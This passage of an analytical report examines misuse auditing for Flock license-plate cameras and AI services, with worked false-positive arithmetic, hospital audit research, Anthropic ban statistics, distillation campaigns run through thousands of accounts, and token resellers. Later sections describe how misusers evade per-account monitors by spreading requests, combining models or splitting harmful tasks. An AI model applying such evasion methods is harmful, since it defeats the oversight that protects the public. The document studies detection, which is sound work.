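Eric Atstupenas, general counsel of the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, gives similar advice in Security Management's *Clocking Flock*. He wants supervisors to compare officers' stated reasons with the case records. He also wants them to hold audits at random times instead of when a compliance rule requires one, since an officer who knows the audit date can behave until it has passed.

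### How many flags are right

Software can examine all of a user's searches together, so it doesn't have to rely on chance to find misuse. Suppose 0.5 per cent of Flock's 140,000 active users misuse the system, and a detector flags 80 per cent of the misusers and 1 per cent of the honest users. These figures are again illustrations, not measurements of Flock's Audit Assistance.

- There are 700 misusers, and the detector flags 560 of them.
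- There are 139,300 honest users, and it flags 1,393 of them.
- Of the 1,953 people it flags, 560 are misusers, or 29 per cent.

A detector that is wrong about only one honest user in a hundred sounds accurate, yet about seven in ten of its flags are false positives. The reason is that there are 199 honest users for every misuser. The share of correct flags changes a great deal with the number of misusers, even though the detector stays the same:

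| Share of users who misuse the system | Misusers flagged | Honest users flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 56 | 1,399 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 560 | 1,393 | 29% |
| 5% | 5,600 | 1,330 | 81% |

When misuse is rare, reducing false positives helps more than catching the last few misusers. In the middle row, catching every misuser would raise the share of correct flags only from 29 to 33 per cent. Reducing the share of honest users flagged from 1 to 0.1 per cent would instead raise it to 80 per cent.

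The detector should also assess users rather than individual searches. Software that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of Houston's searches of Dunwoody's cameras would produce about 9,600 false positives from that department alone.

### Who should check the flags

The 1,953 flags average about one for every three of the 6,000 agencies. A sergeant who knows the officer and can open the case file might resolve a flag in an afternoon.

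If a central team checked the same flags, with each taking three hours and a new batch arriving every month, it would need about 37 full-time investigators, who would spend much of their time asking agencies for case files. It makes more sense for the provider to run the software and for the agencies to check the flags, except when a flag concerns an agency's chief or the person who would check it.

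That arrangement is weaker at small agencies. At a misuse rate of 0.5 per cent, an agency with 23 users has an 89 per cent chance of having no misusers. If it has none, every flag it receives will be a false positive, and a supervisor who has never seen a real one may start dismissing them unread. The provider could guard against this by rechecking a few dismissed flags.

Flock's auditing system flagged 32 searches that police officers in McDonough, Georgia, made between January and July 2026, and the department concluded that all 32 followed its policy, WSB-TV reported. This could mean that every flag was a false positive, or that the department was too lenient with its own officers. The chief still tightened the rules. Officers must now enter a case number with each search, and the department will review searches every week.

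### Two anomalies in Arizona

In August 2026, two suburbs of Phoenix announced within a week of each other that audits had found an "anomaly" in their officers' use of license-plate readers. *Chandler Discontinues Use of Flock’s Automated License Plate Readers* (City of Chandler, 2026) described that city's anomaly as the first in three years that normal police work couldn't explain. Chandler stopped using its 40 fixed Flock cameras. Six days later, *Chandler police officer under investigation for potential Flock camera misuse resigns* (Wong and Lum, 2026) reported that the officer under investigation had left the force.

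The other suburb, Surprise, suspended its system, according to Wong (2026), in *Surprise identifies 'anomaly' in use of license plate reader system*. It also put an officer on leave. The following week it cancelled its Flock contract and asked the company to remove the equipment (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Surprise cancels Flock contract, asks company to remove all equipment*). Several Arizona cities were investigating suspected misuse at the time, so this case may not have been the only reason for the cancellation.

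The department cleared the officer of any wrongdoing on August 26 (Johnson, 2026, *Surprise Police officer cleared in license plate reader system review*). ABC15's *Surprise officer cleared of misusing license plate readers* (2026) attributed the alarm to a technical anomaly. By then the officer had been under public suspicion for two weeks, and the contract for the cameras had ended.

When the two cities made their announcements, residents could not tell which officer had done something wrong. A department could reduce the harm by checking the case file before suspending anyone, but it would have to act quickly because a real stalker could keep searching in the meantime. Suspending only the officer's login is a milder first step than putting the officer on leave, and it stops the searches just as well.

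Flock's new automatic lockouts work this way, but they take effect before anyone has checked the flag. In the illustration above, they would shut out about 1,400 honest officers, some in the middle of an investigation. A lockout is a nuisance if an administrator lifts it within the hour, but if the administrator is away for the weekend, it could delay a search for a missing child unless another officer runs the search.

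### Bans and appeals at an AI company

AI companies act on far more flags. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many of the banned users appeal and how many appeals succeed. Its January update (Anthropic, 2026) covers the second half of 2025, and its July update (Anthropic, 2026) covers the first half of 2026.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
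| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The 3.3 per cent reversal rate is the share of appeals that succeed. It leaves out honest users who were never banned and banned users who never appealed, so it is not Anthropic's false-positive rate, which is the share of all honest users whom the company wrongly bans.

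Fewer than 4 per cent of bans led to an appeal in either period. An honest user might open another account or switch to a competitor instead of appealing, and a spammer with a thousand accounts may not bother to appeal either, so Anthropic can't learn much about who was innocent from who didn't appeal. Anthropic also judges the appeals itself and may repeat its original mistake. Some bans are unrelated to dangerous requests, such as those for using Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

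If every ban reversed on appeal was a mistake, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 1,700 accounts in the second half of 2025. If banned users who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the total would be about 47,000. For the first half of 2026, the same two calculations give 42,000 and 1.2 million. The higher figures are probably much too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal, but the published data can't rule them out.

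The rise from 3.3 to 10.6 per cent is also hard to interpret. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned nearly eight times as many accounts, or it may have become more willing to admit them. Comparing companies is difficult too. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that online platforms in the European Union reversed about 30 per cent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested with them. Many of those decisions concerned single posts rather than whole accounts, so the figure doesn't show that Anthropic's bans are more accurate than the platforms' decisions.

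Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026. Spending five minutes checking each one would take more than 650 people working eight hours every day, so software almost certainly makes most of these decisions alone. For many users, an appeal must be the first chance for a person to review the case, if a person reviews it at all. A police department dealing with one flag, by contrast, can investigate before it punishes anyone.

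Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company can run several classifiers at once, each designed to detect one kind of harm. If ten such classifiers each wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of honest users, and rarely the same users, together they would wrongly flag nearly 1 per cent.

Software makes fewer mistakes when it can compare content with a list of known material. Anthropic checks uploaded images against digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. These matches produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports it sent to the American clearinghouse for such cases in the first half of 2026. A match is strong evidence even when the offence is rare. Nobody has a comparable list for stalkers' searches or for requests from a new hacking group.

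### Looking for a legitimate reason

Hospitals faced the problem of false positives long before AI companies did. Staff often need a patient's record in a hurry, so hospitals tend to give them wide access and look for misuse afterwards. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) describes a way to find which accesses the hospital's other records can explain, rather than which ones look odd.

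Suppose Dr Dave opens Alice's record. The software looks for a chain of entries that starts with Alice and ends with Dr Dave, such as an appointment she had with him. If it finds one, it can explain the access in a sentence Alice would understand. An appointment with some other doctor isn't enough, because it doesn't explain why Dr Dave in particular looked. Auditors can then concentrate on the unexplained accesses.

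Fabbri and LeFevre tested the idea on a week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, in which about 12,000 users opened or changed 124,000 patients' records 4.5 million times. Four simple reasons explained 90 per cent of these accesses: the employee had an appointment with the patient, had seen the patient on a visit, had written a document about the patient, or had opened the record before.

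Most of that success came from the last reason. When an employee opened a record for the first time, the other three explained only about 11 per cent of accesses. Appointments usually name only the doctor, so the software couldn't connect the patient to the nurse who worked with that doctor.

The researchers therefore had the software work out who worked together. For each pair of employees, it looked at the patients whose records both had opened and added up

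1 ÷ *n*²

for each such patient, where *n* is the number of employees who had opened that patient's record. Two people who were the only ones to open a record get a quarter of a point for it, while two out of twenty get 1/400. The software then divided the staff into groups with strong links. One group clearly matched the cancer centre. Another matched psychiatric care and included the medical students who were training there that week, whom a list of departments would have put elsewhere.

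Using groups based on the first six days, the software could explain over 94 per cent of all accesses on the seventh. To check that it wasn't accepting everything, the researchers added an equal number of fake accesses, each pairing a random employee with a random patient. When they tested the software on first-time accesses using these groups, more than 90 per cent of the accesses it explained were real.

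But 6 per cent of 4.5 million is 270,000 accesses a week, still far too many for people to investigate. Most of them were probably legitimate, and went unexplained partly because the researchers lacked some of the hospital's data. With laboratory, medication and X-ray records added, the simplest explanations covered 34 per cent of first-time accesses, up from 13 per cent.

Real snoopers are also harder to spot than the fake ones because they look up people they know rather than random patients. Some of those people are colleagues, who may be patients in the snooper's own unit. And if the software accepts "opened the record before" as a reason, it will excuse every visit after a snooper's first. In the hospital email trial, repeat offenders nearly always went back to the same patient. A hospital using this method would have to check the first access separately, and count an earlier access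 as a reason for a later one only if the earlier one had itself been explained.

A police version would look for a case that connects the officer to the car. The agency holds those records, not Flock, which is another reason for agencies to do this part of the work. The method would have trouble with a case like one in Goodyear, Arizona, where an officer resigned during an investigation into his alleged misuse of Flock. According to the Institute for Justice, he had searched for a crime victim's plates 36 times and had also looked up her ex-boyfriend's. A victim's car may well appear in a case file, so the software might have found a reason for the searches. It would also need to count how often an officer searches for the same car.

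Research on records shared between hospitals is closer to the problem of access sprawl, but the evidence is thinner. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange* (Hoang, 2026) simulated eight hospitals and clinics with a common record system. One dataset had 500 sessions, including 99 planted anomalies. Simple rules flagged sessions for signs such as opening a record at odd hours or long after the patient had gone home. In the best result, the rules caught all 99 anomalies, and about 85 per cent of the sessions they flagged were anomalies. In a baseline run on the same data they caught none, so the settings probably mattered a great deal.

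Even the best result wouldn't carry over to a real network. Hoang planted the same kinds of anomaly that the rules looked for, and made one session in five anomalous. The rules wrongly flagged about 4.4 per cent of normal sessions. A detector with that error rate, applied to 140,000 users of whom 0.5 per cent were misusers, would flag all 700 misusers and about 6,100 honest users, so only about one flag in ten would be right.

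In a second, noisier dataset of 1,000 sessions, the rules caught about half of the anomalies. Isolation Forest, a program that looks for entries that are easy to separate from the rest, was right in over 90 per cent of its flags but caught only about 9 per cent of the anomalies. A busy reviewer might prefer it because few of its flags would be false alarms, but they would not learn about most of the misuse.

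### Measuring what a detector misses

Flock's evidence for Audit Assistance has the same gap. Langley wrote that the tool had "been associated with arrests" of several officers (Youn and Kindelan, 2026, *Flock announces security changes after dozens of reports of law enforcement abuse*). The ACLU objected that nobody knows how many officers are misusing the system. If the tool had led to 60 arrests, it could have caught 95 per cent of 63 misusers or 5 per cent of 1,200.

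The number of known cases can't replace the missing total, because it depends on who is looking. In June 2026, Flock told reporters that it knew of 15 incidents, according to The Drive. In August, The Washington Post published a count of 46 officers based on a search of police and court records, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that misuse tripled over the summer.

The easiest test would use cases that came to light by other means. In Indian River County, Florida, prosecutors charged a sheriff's sergeant who had allegedly searched hundreds of times for someone he was in a relationship with. A reporter had noticed odd patterns in the public search logs. If the county had turned Audit Assistance on, Flock could check whether the tool had flagged him before the reporter noticed, and could publish the same information for every such case. If the county hadn't, Flock could run the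 tool on his old searches. As with outside tips to AI companies, though, the result would probably make the tool look better than it is.

Planted test searches avoid this problem. If the tool flagged 80 out of 100 imitation stalkers, its true catch rate for that kind of behaviour would probably lie between 71 and 87 per cent. The evaluator should design the searches without knowing the tool's rules, or the test will have the same weakness as Hoang's. Some of the imitation stalkers should search only once or twice, or borrow a real case number. If the agencies' administrators don't know about the test either, it will also show how many check the flags they receive.

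To measure how common real misuse is, which planted searches can't do, independent investigators would have to pick users at random, whether or not the tool had flagged them, and check their searches against the case files. Suppose they checked 2,000 of Flock's users and found ten misusers, eight of whom the tool had flagged. The tool's catch rate could plausibly be anything from 44 to 97 per cent, so the sample would be too small to judge the tool directly.

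The same sample would be much more useful for estimating the total number of misusers. Finding ten among 2,000 users would suggest between about 340 and 1,290 among all 140,000, assuming the investigators recognised every one. If the tool had led to 60 arrests, it would have caught between about 5 and 18 per cent of the misusers. At three hours per user, the investigation would take 6,000 hours, or a little over three years' work for one person.

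## What happens when no single operator can see the misuse?

Software that compares each user with their colleagues can't find misuse that is visible only across several organisations, because no single operator holds enough of the evidence. On a license-plate network, an officer in another state can search a town's cameras under laws and rules that the town has no say in. With an AI model, one company can send its requests through thousands of accounts, each of which resembles an ordinary customer's.

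### A search across 83,000 cameras

On May 9, 2025, a sergeant at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched Flock's network for a woman whose partner reported that she had had an abortion. He entered "had an abortion, search for female" as his reason. 404 Media's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide* broke the story later that month and noted that the search included cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal.

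The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, later obtained the search logs and police records. The sergeant had run two searches. The first went back a week and covered 17,684 cameras in 1,295 networks. The second went back a month and covered 83,345 cameras in 6,809 networks.

The sheriff said his deputies had only wanted to check on the woman's welfare, and Flock called her a missing person. But the lead detective's affidavit described a death investigation into a "non-viable fetus," and said deputies had asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. The prosecutors said Texas law didn't allow it. Langley defended the search to Forbes, saying everything was "working as it should be."

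The search would have passed most of the checks described so far. The sergeant gave a real case number and an unusually frank reason, and his department supported him. According to EFF, the search may have broken the law in Washington and Illinois, but police there had only a copy of the log entry. They would have had to find that entry among all the others, and even then they couldn't open the Texas case file.

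EFF argues that outside agencies should have seen the word "abortion" and questioned the search. Its account doesn't mention any that did. With thousands of copies of the entry, each agency could assume that another would deal with it. Having everyone check would also be wasteful. If someone at each of the 6,809 networks had spent ten seconds on this entry, the total would have been about 19 hours for a single search.

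Flock's filters can look for forbidden words much more easily but, as EFF points out, officers can get past them by giving a vaguer reason. The filters therefore work best on officers who don't know they are doing anything wrong.

### How federal requests reached San Francisco's cameras

California law forbids police to share license plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. The San Francisco Police Department's *26-011 ALPR Data Searches* goes further and forbids the city's officers to run searches at those agencies' request. KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies* reports that a routine audit in May 2026 found 299 improper searches over about a year, none of them made by San Francisco officers.

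According to minutes of a June meeting of the San Francisco Police Commission (2026), the city's police department had opened its cameras to the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a law enforcement agency within the state, as California law allows. Analysts from another body, the Western States Information Network, then used the centre's access to search the data on behalf of agencies that had no right to it. The network said its analysts hadn't known about the law.

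Piedmont Exedra's *Flock Safety denies that feds directly accessed San Francisco's camera system* (2026) reported the company's response. The denial is consistent with the police account, because the access belonged to a Californian agency. For the same reason, a setting that blocks federal and out-of-state agencies would not have prevented that access. UWCHR also found a few local agencies in Washington State searching on behalf of federal immigration officers.

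The 299 searches made up 0.005 per cent of the total, which implies about six million searches. An auditor who picked 1,000 of them at random would have had only a 5 per cent chance of seeing an improper one. The 299 were easier to find because their log entries named the agencies that had requested them. Analysts who didn't know about the ban had no reason to leave the names out. Anyone who did know would probably have been more careful, so there may have been other improper searches that the auditors couldn't recognise.

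Each of the 299 searches also went to between 531 and 763 other agencies. Together they must have left between 159,000 and 228,000 entries in those agencies' logs, yet the published accounts don't mention anyone finding them before San Francisco did.

San Francisco cut off both organisations but couldn't recall any information they had already passed on. *Feds ‘improperly’ accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds* (Vân Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether immigration agencies had received any of it indirectly. The article also reported an earlier and much larger breach, in which out-of-state agencies accessed the city's data 1.6 million times between 2024 and 2025.

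### When the sharing settings fail

Pflugerville, a Texas town of about 68,000 people, tried to limit searches of data from its 28 cameras to 83 authorised agencies, according to Tech Brew's *How 1 town’s Flock data reached 459 agencies*. A resident's public records request showed that 459 outside agencies had searched the data about 1.6 million times in six months. Pflugerville's own police ran 5,078 searches in that time.

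FOX 7 Austin's *Flock cameras in Texas* reported that a city councilman said the town's settings had been correct and should have blocked statewide and national sharing. A city spokesperson said Flock had disclosed a bug that let the town's records appear in national searches. Flock's monthly dashboard for the police showed only searches by local officers and authorised agencies, and its public web page for the town listed just 78 outside organisations. The log held the full record, but the summaries officials were likely to read omitted most of it.

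In the summer of 2026 the council voted unanimously to end the contract, and the town covered the cameras. The police chief still considered them valuable, but said his department had lost confidence in the system and in Flock.

Mountain View, California, had a similar experience. The city said Flock had turned on a nationwide search setting without the police department's knowledge, according to ABC7 News' *Mountain View officials allege federal, state agencies accessed Flock camera data*. Several federal agencies accessed the data as a result, including firearms investigators in Kentucky and Tennessee and an air force base in Virginia. The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) dates the access to 2024, when the city had only one camera running. The police discovered it much later through their own audit.

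The outside officers who searched these two towns' cameras may have had good reasons for every search and may not have known whose cameras they were, so an audit of their conduct could find nothing wrong. The towns needed a simpler check that compared the agencies in the full log with the agencies they had authorised. In Pflugerville, that would have meant comparing a list of 459 names with a list of 83, which takes minutes in a spreadsheet and doesn't require anyone to judge an officer's purpose.

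This check is much less useful to a department that has authorised almost everyone. KEDT (2026) reported that Round Rock, also in Texas, shared its data with 1,453 agencies, more than half of them outside the state, and didn't have written agreements with all of them. According to The Texas Tribune, agencies without signed agreements could also look up plates captured by the state police's cameras until new limits took effect. Some departments don't know how widely they share their data. Atstupenas told Security Management about a police chief who hadn't realised that his department had joined the nationwide lookup.

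### Why a town can't judge outside searches

Utah News Dispatch's *Most of this Utah county’s license plate camera data* describes an investigation by the Utah Civic Compact, an advocacy group, into the records of ten cameras in Weber County, Utah. Police searched the cameras' data 5.1 million times between February 2022 and July 2026. Almost 97 per cent of the searches came from outside Utah, and Houston's police ran over a third of them all. The searchers worked in 45 states, according to the Utah broadcaster KSL. Nobody has alleged a fault in the settings.

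Utah law allows searches only for active criminal investigations, outstanding warrants, missing or endangered people and stolen vehicles. The Utah Civic Compact says that only an audit of all 3,343 agencies that have searched the county's data could show whether the outside searches broke this law. Utah Public Radio's *Utah Gov. Spencer Cox calls for review of Flock cameras* (2026) reports that the governor has since called for a review of the state's use of the cameras.

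Weber County could not judge one of Houston's searches without a case file that only Houston has, and the county has no power to demand it. Checking even one in a thousand of the out-of-state searches would mean writing to other departments about nearly 5,000 searches. Many departments would probably give low priority to explaining a two-year-old search to a county in Utah.

Careful supervision of a town's own officers doesn't reveal misuse by outside agencies. Bluffton, South Carolina, has quarterly civilian audits and software that flags irregular searches, and it has promised a public transparency portal. DeFlock The USA's *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026) points out that these measures cover only searches by local accounts. The campaigning site overstates the problem by suggesting that the town can't see outside searches at all. Its figures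 come from a rural North Carolina county's log, which recorded 6,389,309 searches by 4,129 agencies in five months. Bluffton's auditors could ask for the same kind of log and count each agency's searches, though they couldn't judge whether those searches were proper.

In a sample of 300,000 of the North Carolina searches, 84.4 per cent covered more than 1,000 networks at once. Houston's police were again the heaviest users, with 327,222 searches, and they also appear nearly a million times in Dunwoody's log. Many of these entries must be copies of the same searches. It therefore makes sense to check an officer's purpose where the officer works. Someone in Houston could check one case file on behalf of thousands of agencies, which would otherwise each have to ask Houston separately.

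The agency that owns the cameras can still control who has access to them. KSL reports that Ogden, the largest city in Weber County, has closed its cameras to outsiders, who must ask the department for data. Salt Lake City's police have taken a similar approach with about 70 cameras from another vendor, Motorola. Motorola's cameras, like Flock's, can share data widely. TownLift's *Park City and Summit County share drivers’ location data with ICE* (2026) found that a ski town's Motorola cameras sent data to a network of more than 4,000 agencies.

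### One customer behind thousands of accounts

An AI company, by contrast, can often read the requests but may not know that they come from the same customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of secretly using Claude's answers to train their own models. The campaigns involved more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages just under 700 per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks.

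Anthropic described several more campaigns in its September report. The largest, which it attributed to Alibaba, produced over 151 million exchanges in three months, about nine times the total for the three February campaigns.

| Company Anthropic named | When | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 | No separate figure |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
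| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million | No separate figure |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or up to about 850 per account. The Xiaomi campaign averaged about 13 per account per day, which would not look unusual for a single customer.

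Anthropic noticed the February campaigns because of similarities between accounts that should have been unrelated. Some shared payment methods or were active at the same times. Many sent huge numbers of similar requests, focused on a few skills that would be valuable for training a model. Technical details of the requests then helped investigators work out which company was responsible. In some cases, other firms had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training.

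Anthropic says it has high confidence in each attribution, but the accused companies are its competitors, and outsiders can't check most of its evidence. Coordinated payments and timing directly support its claim that the accounts belonged together, so that claim is easier to accept than its claim about who was behind them.

### How weak signs add up

A provider can find a campaign like this by combining evidence from many accounts, even if the evidence from each one means little. Suppose, using invented figures, that ordinary customers send a certain kind of request 10 times a day on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of 5. Suppose also that each account in a campaign sends 13 a day, which is about the average in the Xiaomi case.

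If the provider sets its alarm threshold at three standard deviations above the average, an account triggers it only at 25 requests a day. The campaign's accounts stay far below that. Lowering the threshold to 13 requests would catch more of them but also flag roughly a quarter of honest customers.

Now suppose the provider links 100 of the campaign's accounts and looks at their total. A hundred ordinary customers would send about 1,000 requests. Some would send more than usual and others less, and these differences partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total is only 5 × √100 = 50. The campaign's 1,300 requests are therefore six standard deviations above normal. In general, the number of standard deviations is

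√*n* × *d* ÷ *s*,

where *n* is the number of linked accounts, *d* is how many extra requests each one sends, and *s* is the standard deviation for a single customer.

| Accounts linked | Normal total | Campaign's total | Standard deviations above normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 | 0.6 |
| 25 | 250 | 325 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 6.0 |
| 1,500 | 15,000 | 19,500 | 23.2 |

Twenty-five accounts are enough to reach the alarm together, although none would come close alone. The formula assumes that each customer's activity varies independently. But many customers become busier at once, for example when a new model comes out, so the provider should compare the group with other customers on the same day.

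### Linking accounts without joining strangers

The calculation also depends on how the provider chose the accounts. If it picked the 100 busiest out of a million, their total would be far above normal even if all of them were honest. The provider needs a reason other than high activity to group them, such as a shared payment card, activity that starts and stops together, or unusually similar text.

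All of these have innocent explanations. An employer may pay for a hundred employees' accounts with one card. Students may do the same exercise the evening before it is due. An app may attach identical instructions to every customer's request. If 100 students each sent 13 requests instead of 10, their total would be just as far above normal as the campaign's. The arithmetic can show that the accounts have something in common, but somebody still has to find out what.

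Coincidences can also create false links between accounts, because a large provider has many pairs to compare. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If a pattern linked only one innocent pair in a million, it would still produce 500,000 false links. Requiring a second, unrelated match that occurs in one innocent pair in a thousand would cut that to 500. But colleagues tend to share a payment card, working hours and a subject, so a second match between their accounts adds little evidence.

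False links can also spread. If one account shares a payment card with a second, and the second shares a daily schedule with a third, software may put all three in one group even though the first and third have nothing in common. A provider that bans the whole group could shut out someone because of a stranger's behaviour.

A link is therefore a better reason to investigate an account than to ban it. Anthropic says its systems can ask the holders of accounts that show signs of abuse to verify their identity, and that it bans those who don't. An honest student would find the check annoying, but much less harmful than losing the account without warning.

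If the provider never links the accounts, it will have to ban them one at a time. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so it can act against them all together. When it banned nearly 5,000 accounts in the Alibaba case, the activity continued through others.

### Work divided among several models

Sometimes one provider's records don't contain enough evidence of misuse, however well the provider links them. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gave an early demonstration by testing whether models would write code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then one of the strongest models, nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model that anyone could download, usually wasn't capable enough. Each model alone succeeded at most about 3 per cent of the time, but a combination of the two succeeded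 43 per cent of the time.

Another AI model graded the results, so the exact percentages are uncertain, and both models are now long out of date. The difficulty for monitoring remains, because even a perfect record of what the stronger model wrote would have contained only harmless programming.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) tested ways to detect harmful work that someone has divided into harmless-looking requests. It compared judging requests one at a time with judging a user's history. Detectors were scored on the chance that they would rank a harmful case as more suspicious than a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Using the history raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 with one model as the detector, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with another. Both results assume that the provider can trace all of a person's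 requests to that person. Even then, false positives rose sharply when harmful requests made up only a small part of the history.

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) links requests by their content alone. One part of the system learns to recognise requests that serve the same harmful aim, even when they are about different subjects. A second part is meant to keep the system from treating innocent people who ask about related topics as accomplices. In tests, the system caught over 76 per cent of harmful aims, with a false-positive rate below 0.2 per cent. That is a good result, but a provider with ten million harmless requests a day could still get up to 20,000 false flags a day if the rate applied to each request.

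Four months later, Sun reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a different group. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that a provider that can't connect a person's identities needs more than the requests themselves, such as reliable proof of identity or a cost for each new identity.

In a dating-app fraud described in Anthropic's September report, the operators mixed invented people, played by Claude, with real gig workers and charged users to keep chatting. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Another company's model suggested short replies for the gig workers, and an image model produced profile pictures. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companionship app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. The company that supplied the image model would have had even less reason for suspicion,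 since it saw only somebody editing portraits.

### Sharing warnings between companies

In the dating-app case, Anthropic told the other AI companies what it had found and gave Apple and Google information about the apps. After the February campaigns, it also shared technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities. Sharing this information can help because looking for a known campaign is much easier than looking for misuse in general.

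If companies don't warn each other about misuse, one company's precautions may only move it elsewhere. Anthropic writes that the Chinese company Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, which has stronger safeguards. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

Cloud platforms need to be part of the exchange because they have the payment details of customers who reach a model through them. If the model company sends the platform a description of a campaign, the platform can look for matching accounts without handing over its customer list.

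However, a company usually has to find a case before it can warn anyone about it. Suppose a campaign like the one in the numerical example used 36 accounts, 12 at each of three providers. Each provider could link its own 12 accounts, but their total would be 2.1 standard deviations above normal, below the alarm threshold of three. The total for all 36 would be 3.6 above normal, enough to trigger the alarm. If the companies shared only confirmed cases, none of them would have anything to share about this campaign.

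Sharing weaker suspicions would catch more of these campaigns but put innocent customers at greater risk. A business that one company wrongly suspected could lose access to several models at once, and winning an appeal at the first company wouldn't necessarily restore its accounts at the others. Recipients should check a warning against their own evidence before they act on it, and senders should withdraw warnings that turn out to be wrong.

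Companies' reasons to take part also vary with the type of misuse. Distillation threatens the profits of every leading AI company, so they have a common interest in stopping it. Dating fraud harms members of the public, so a company gains little by helping a rival find it.

The published cases show that companies pass on warnings and that these sometimes help with attribution, but not how often a warning leads another company to misuse it had missed or how often it points to an innocent customer. A company that received 100 warnings could publish both numbers without naming anyone.

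Police agencies could share warnings more easily, because they already hold copies of the same log entries. Once San Francisco had decided that a search was improper, every other Californian agency the search had reached had good reason to check its own copy. Flock could notify them all automatically, without revealing anything beyond the entries they already had. At present, agencies seem to learn of such findings mainly from public announcements and the press. Santa Clara County ended its own Flock contract after Mountain View's audit, according to KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026). When KALW asked three other Bay Area police departments about San Francisco's findings, only Berkeley's replied, saying it had no statement.

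## Do identity checks survive resale, borrowed logins and stolen keys?

A warning about an account helps only if the account's owner is the person misusing the system. A log records only a credential, such as a login or an API key, so anyone who reads the log has to assume that the credential's owner was using it. A provider that bans an account makes the same assumption.

Identity checks don't always reveal who is behind a request. When a reseller sends many customers' requests through accounts it controls, the provider's log doesn't identify the customers. When a thief uses a stolen key, the log records the activity under the victim's name. When a police officer runs a search as a favour to a colleague, the log records the officer but not the colleague.

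### How resale works

American AI companies don't offer their leading models in China, but people there can easily buy access. Six of the roughly 30 tenants in one ordinary Beijing office building sell it, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. The security company SOCRadar says the users include professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists. It sees the greatest risk in countries where the models are blocked, such as China, Iran and Russia, but people elsewhere also buy resold access to save money.

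A customer in China typically pays a reseller in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and gets a key to the reseller's server, called a relay or "transfer station." The relay forwards each request to the model through one of a pool of accounts and returns the answer. Pixel Magazine's *Mercado cinzento na China vende Claude a 10% do preço oficial* (2026) summarises research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found that different people supply the accounts, run the relays and sell to the public. When a provider closes an account, the rest of the supply chain keeps working, and a new relay appears within hours.

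Suppose a reseller spreads the requests of 1,000 customers evenly over 50 accounts. If one customer asks for attack code 100 times in a day, each account shows two of those requests, mixed in with everyone else's. If the provider closes one account, the reseller loses 2 per cent of its capacity, and the customer can continue through the other 49. Linking the accounts can expose the reseller, but it doesn't identify the customer. Closing all 50 would also cut off 999 other customers, whose only violation may be buying access that the provider forbids.

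The reseller can tell its customers apart. Most relays run one of two free programs, and the latest version of the newer one includes billing for each user and a tool for auditing prompts, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026). The reseller therefore holds the best record of who sent which request, and it has good reason to keep that record from the provider.

That record is also a risk to the customers. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* points out that a reseller must handle each prompt to forward it, so it can read them all and sell them as material for distillation. If a programmer pastes in her employer's code, the reseller gets that too. Jiang's *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (2026) reports that China's security ministry warned developers about privacy breaches and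 illicit data trading on relays.

### What the relay counts measure

Researchers at the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays, often rounded to 10,800, in eight days of scanning data. Their total had passed 80,000 by the time Markovic wrote about the work. Both counts circulated in September 2026.

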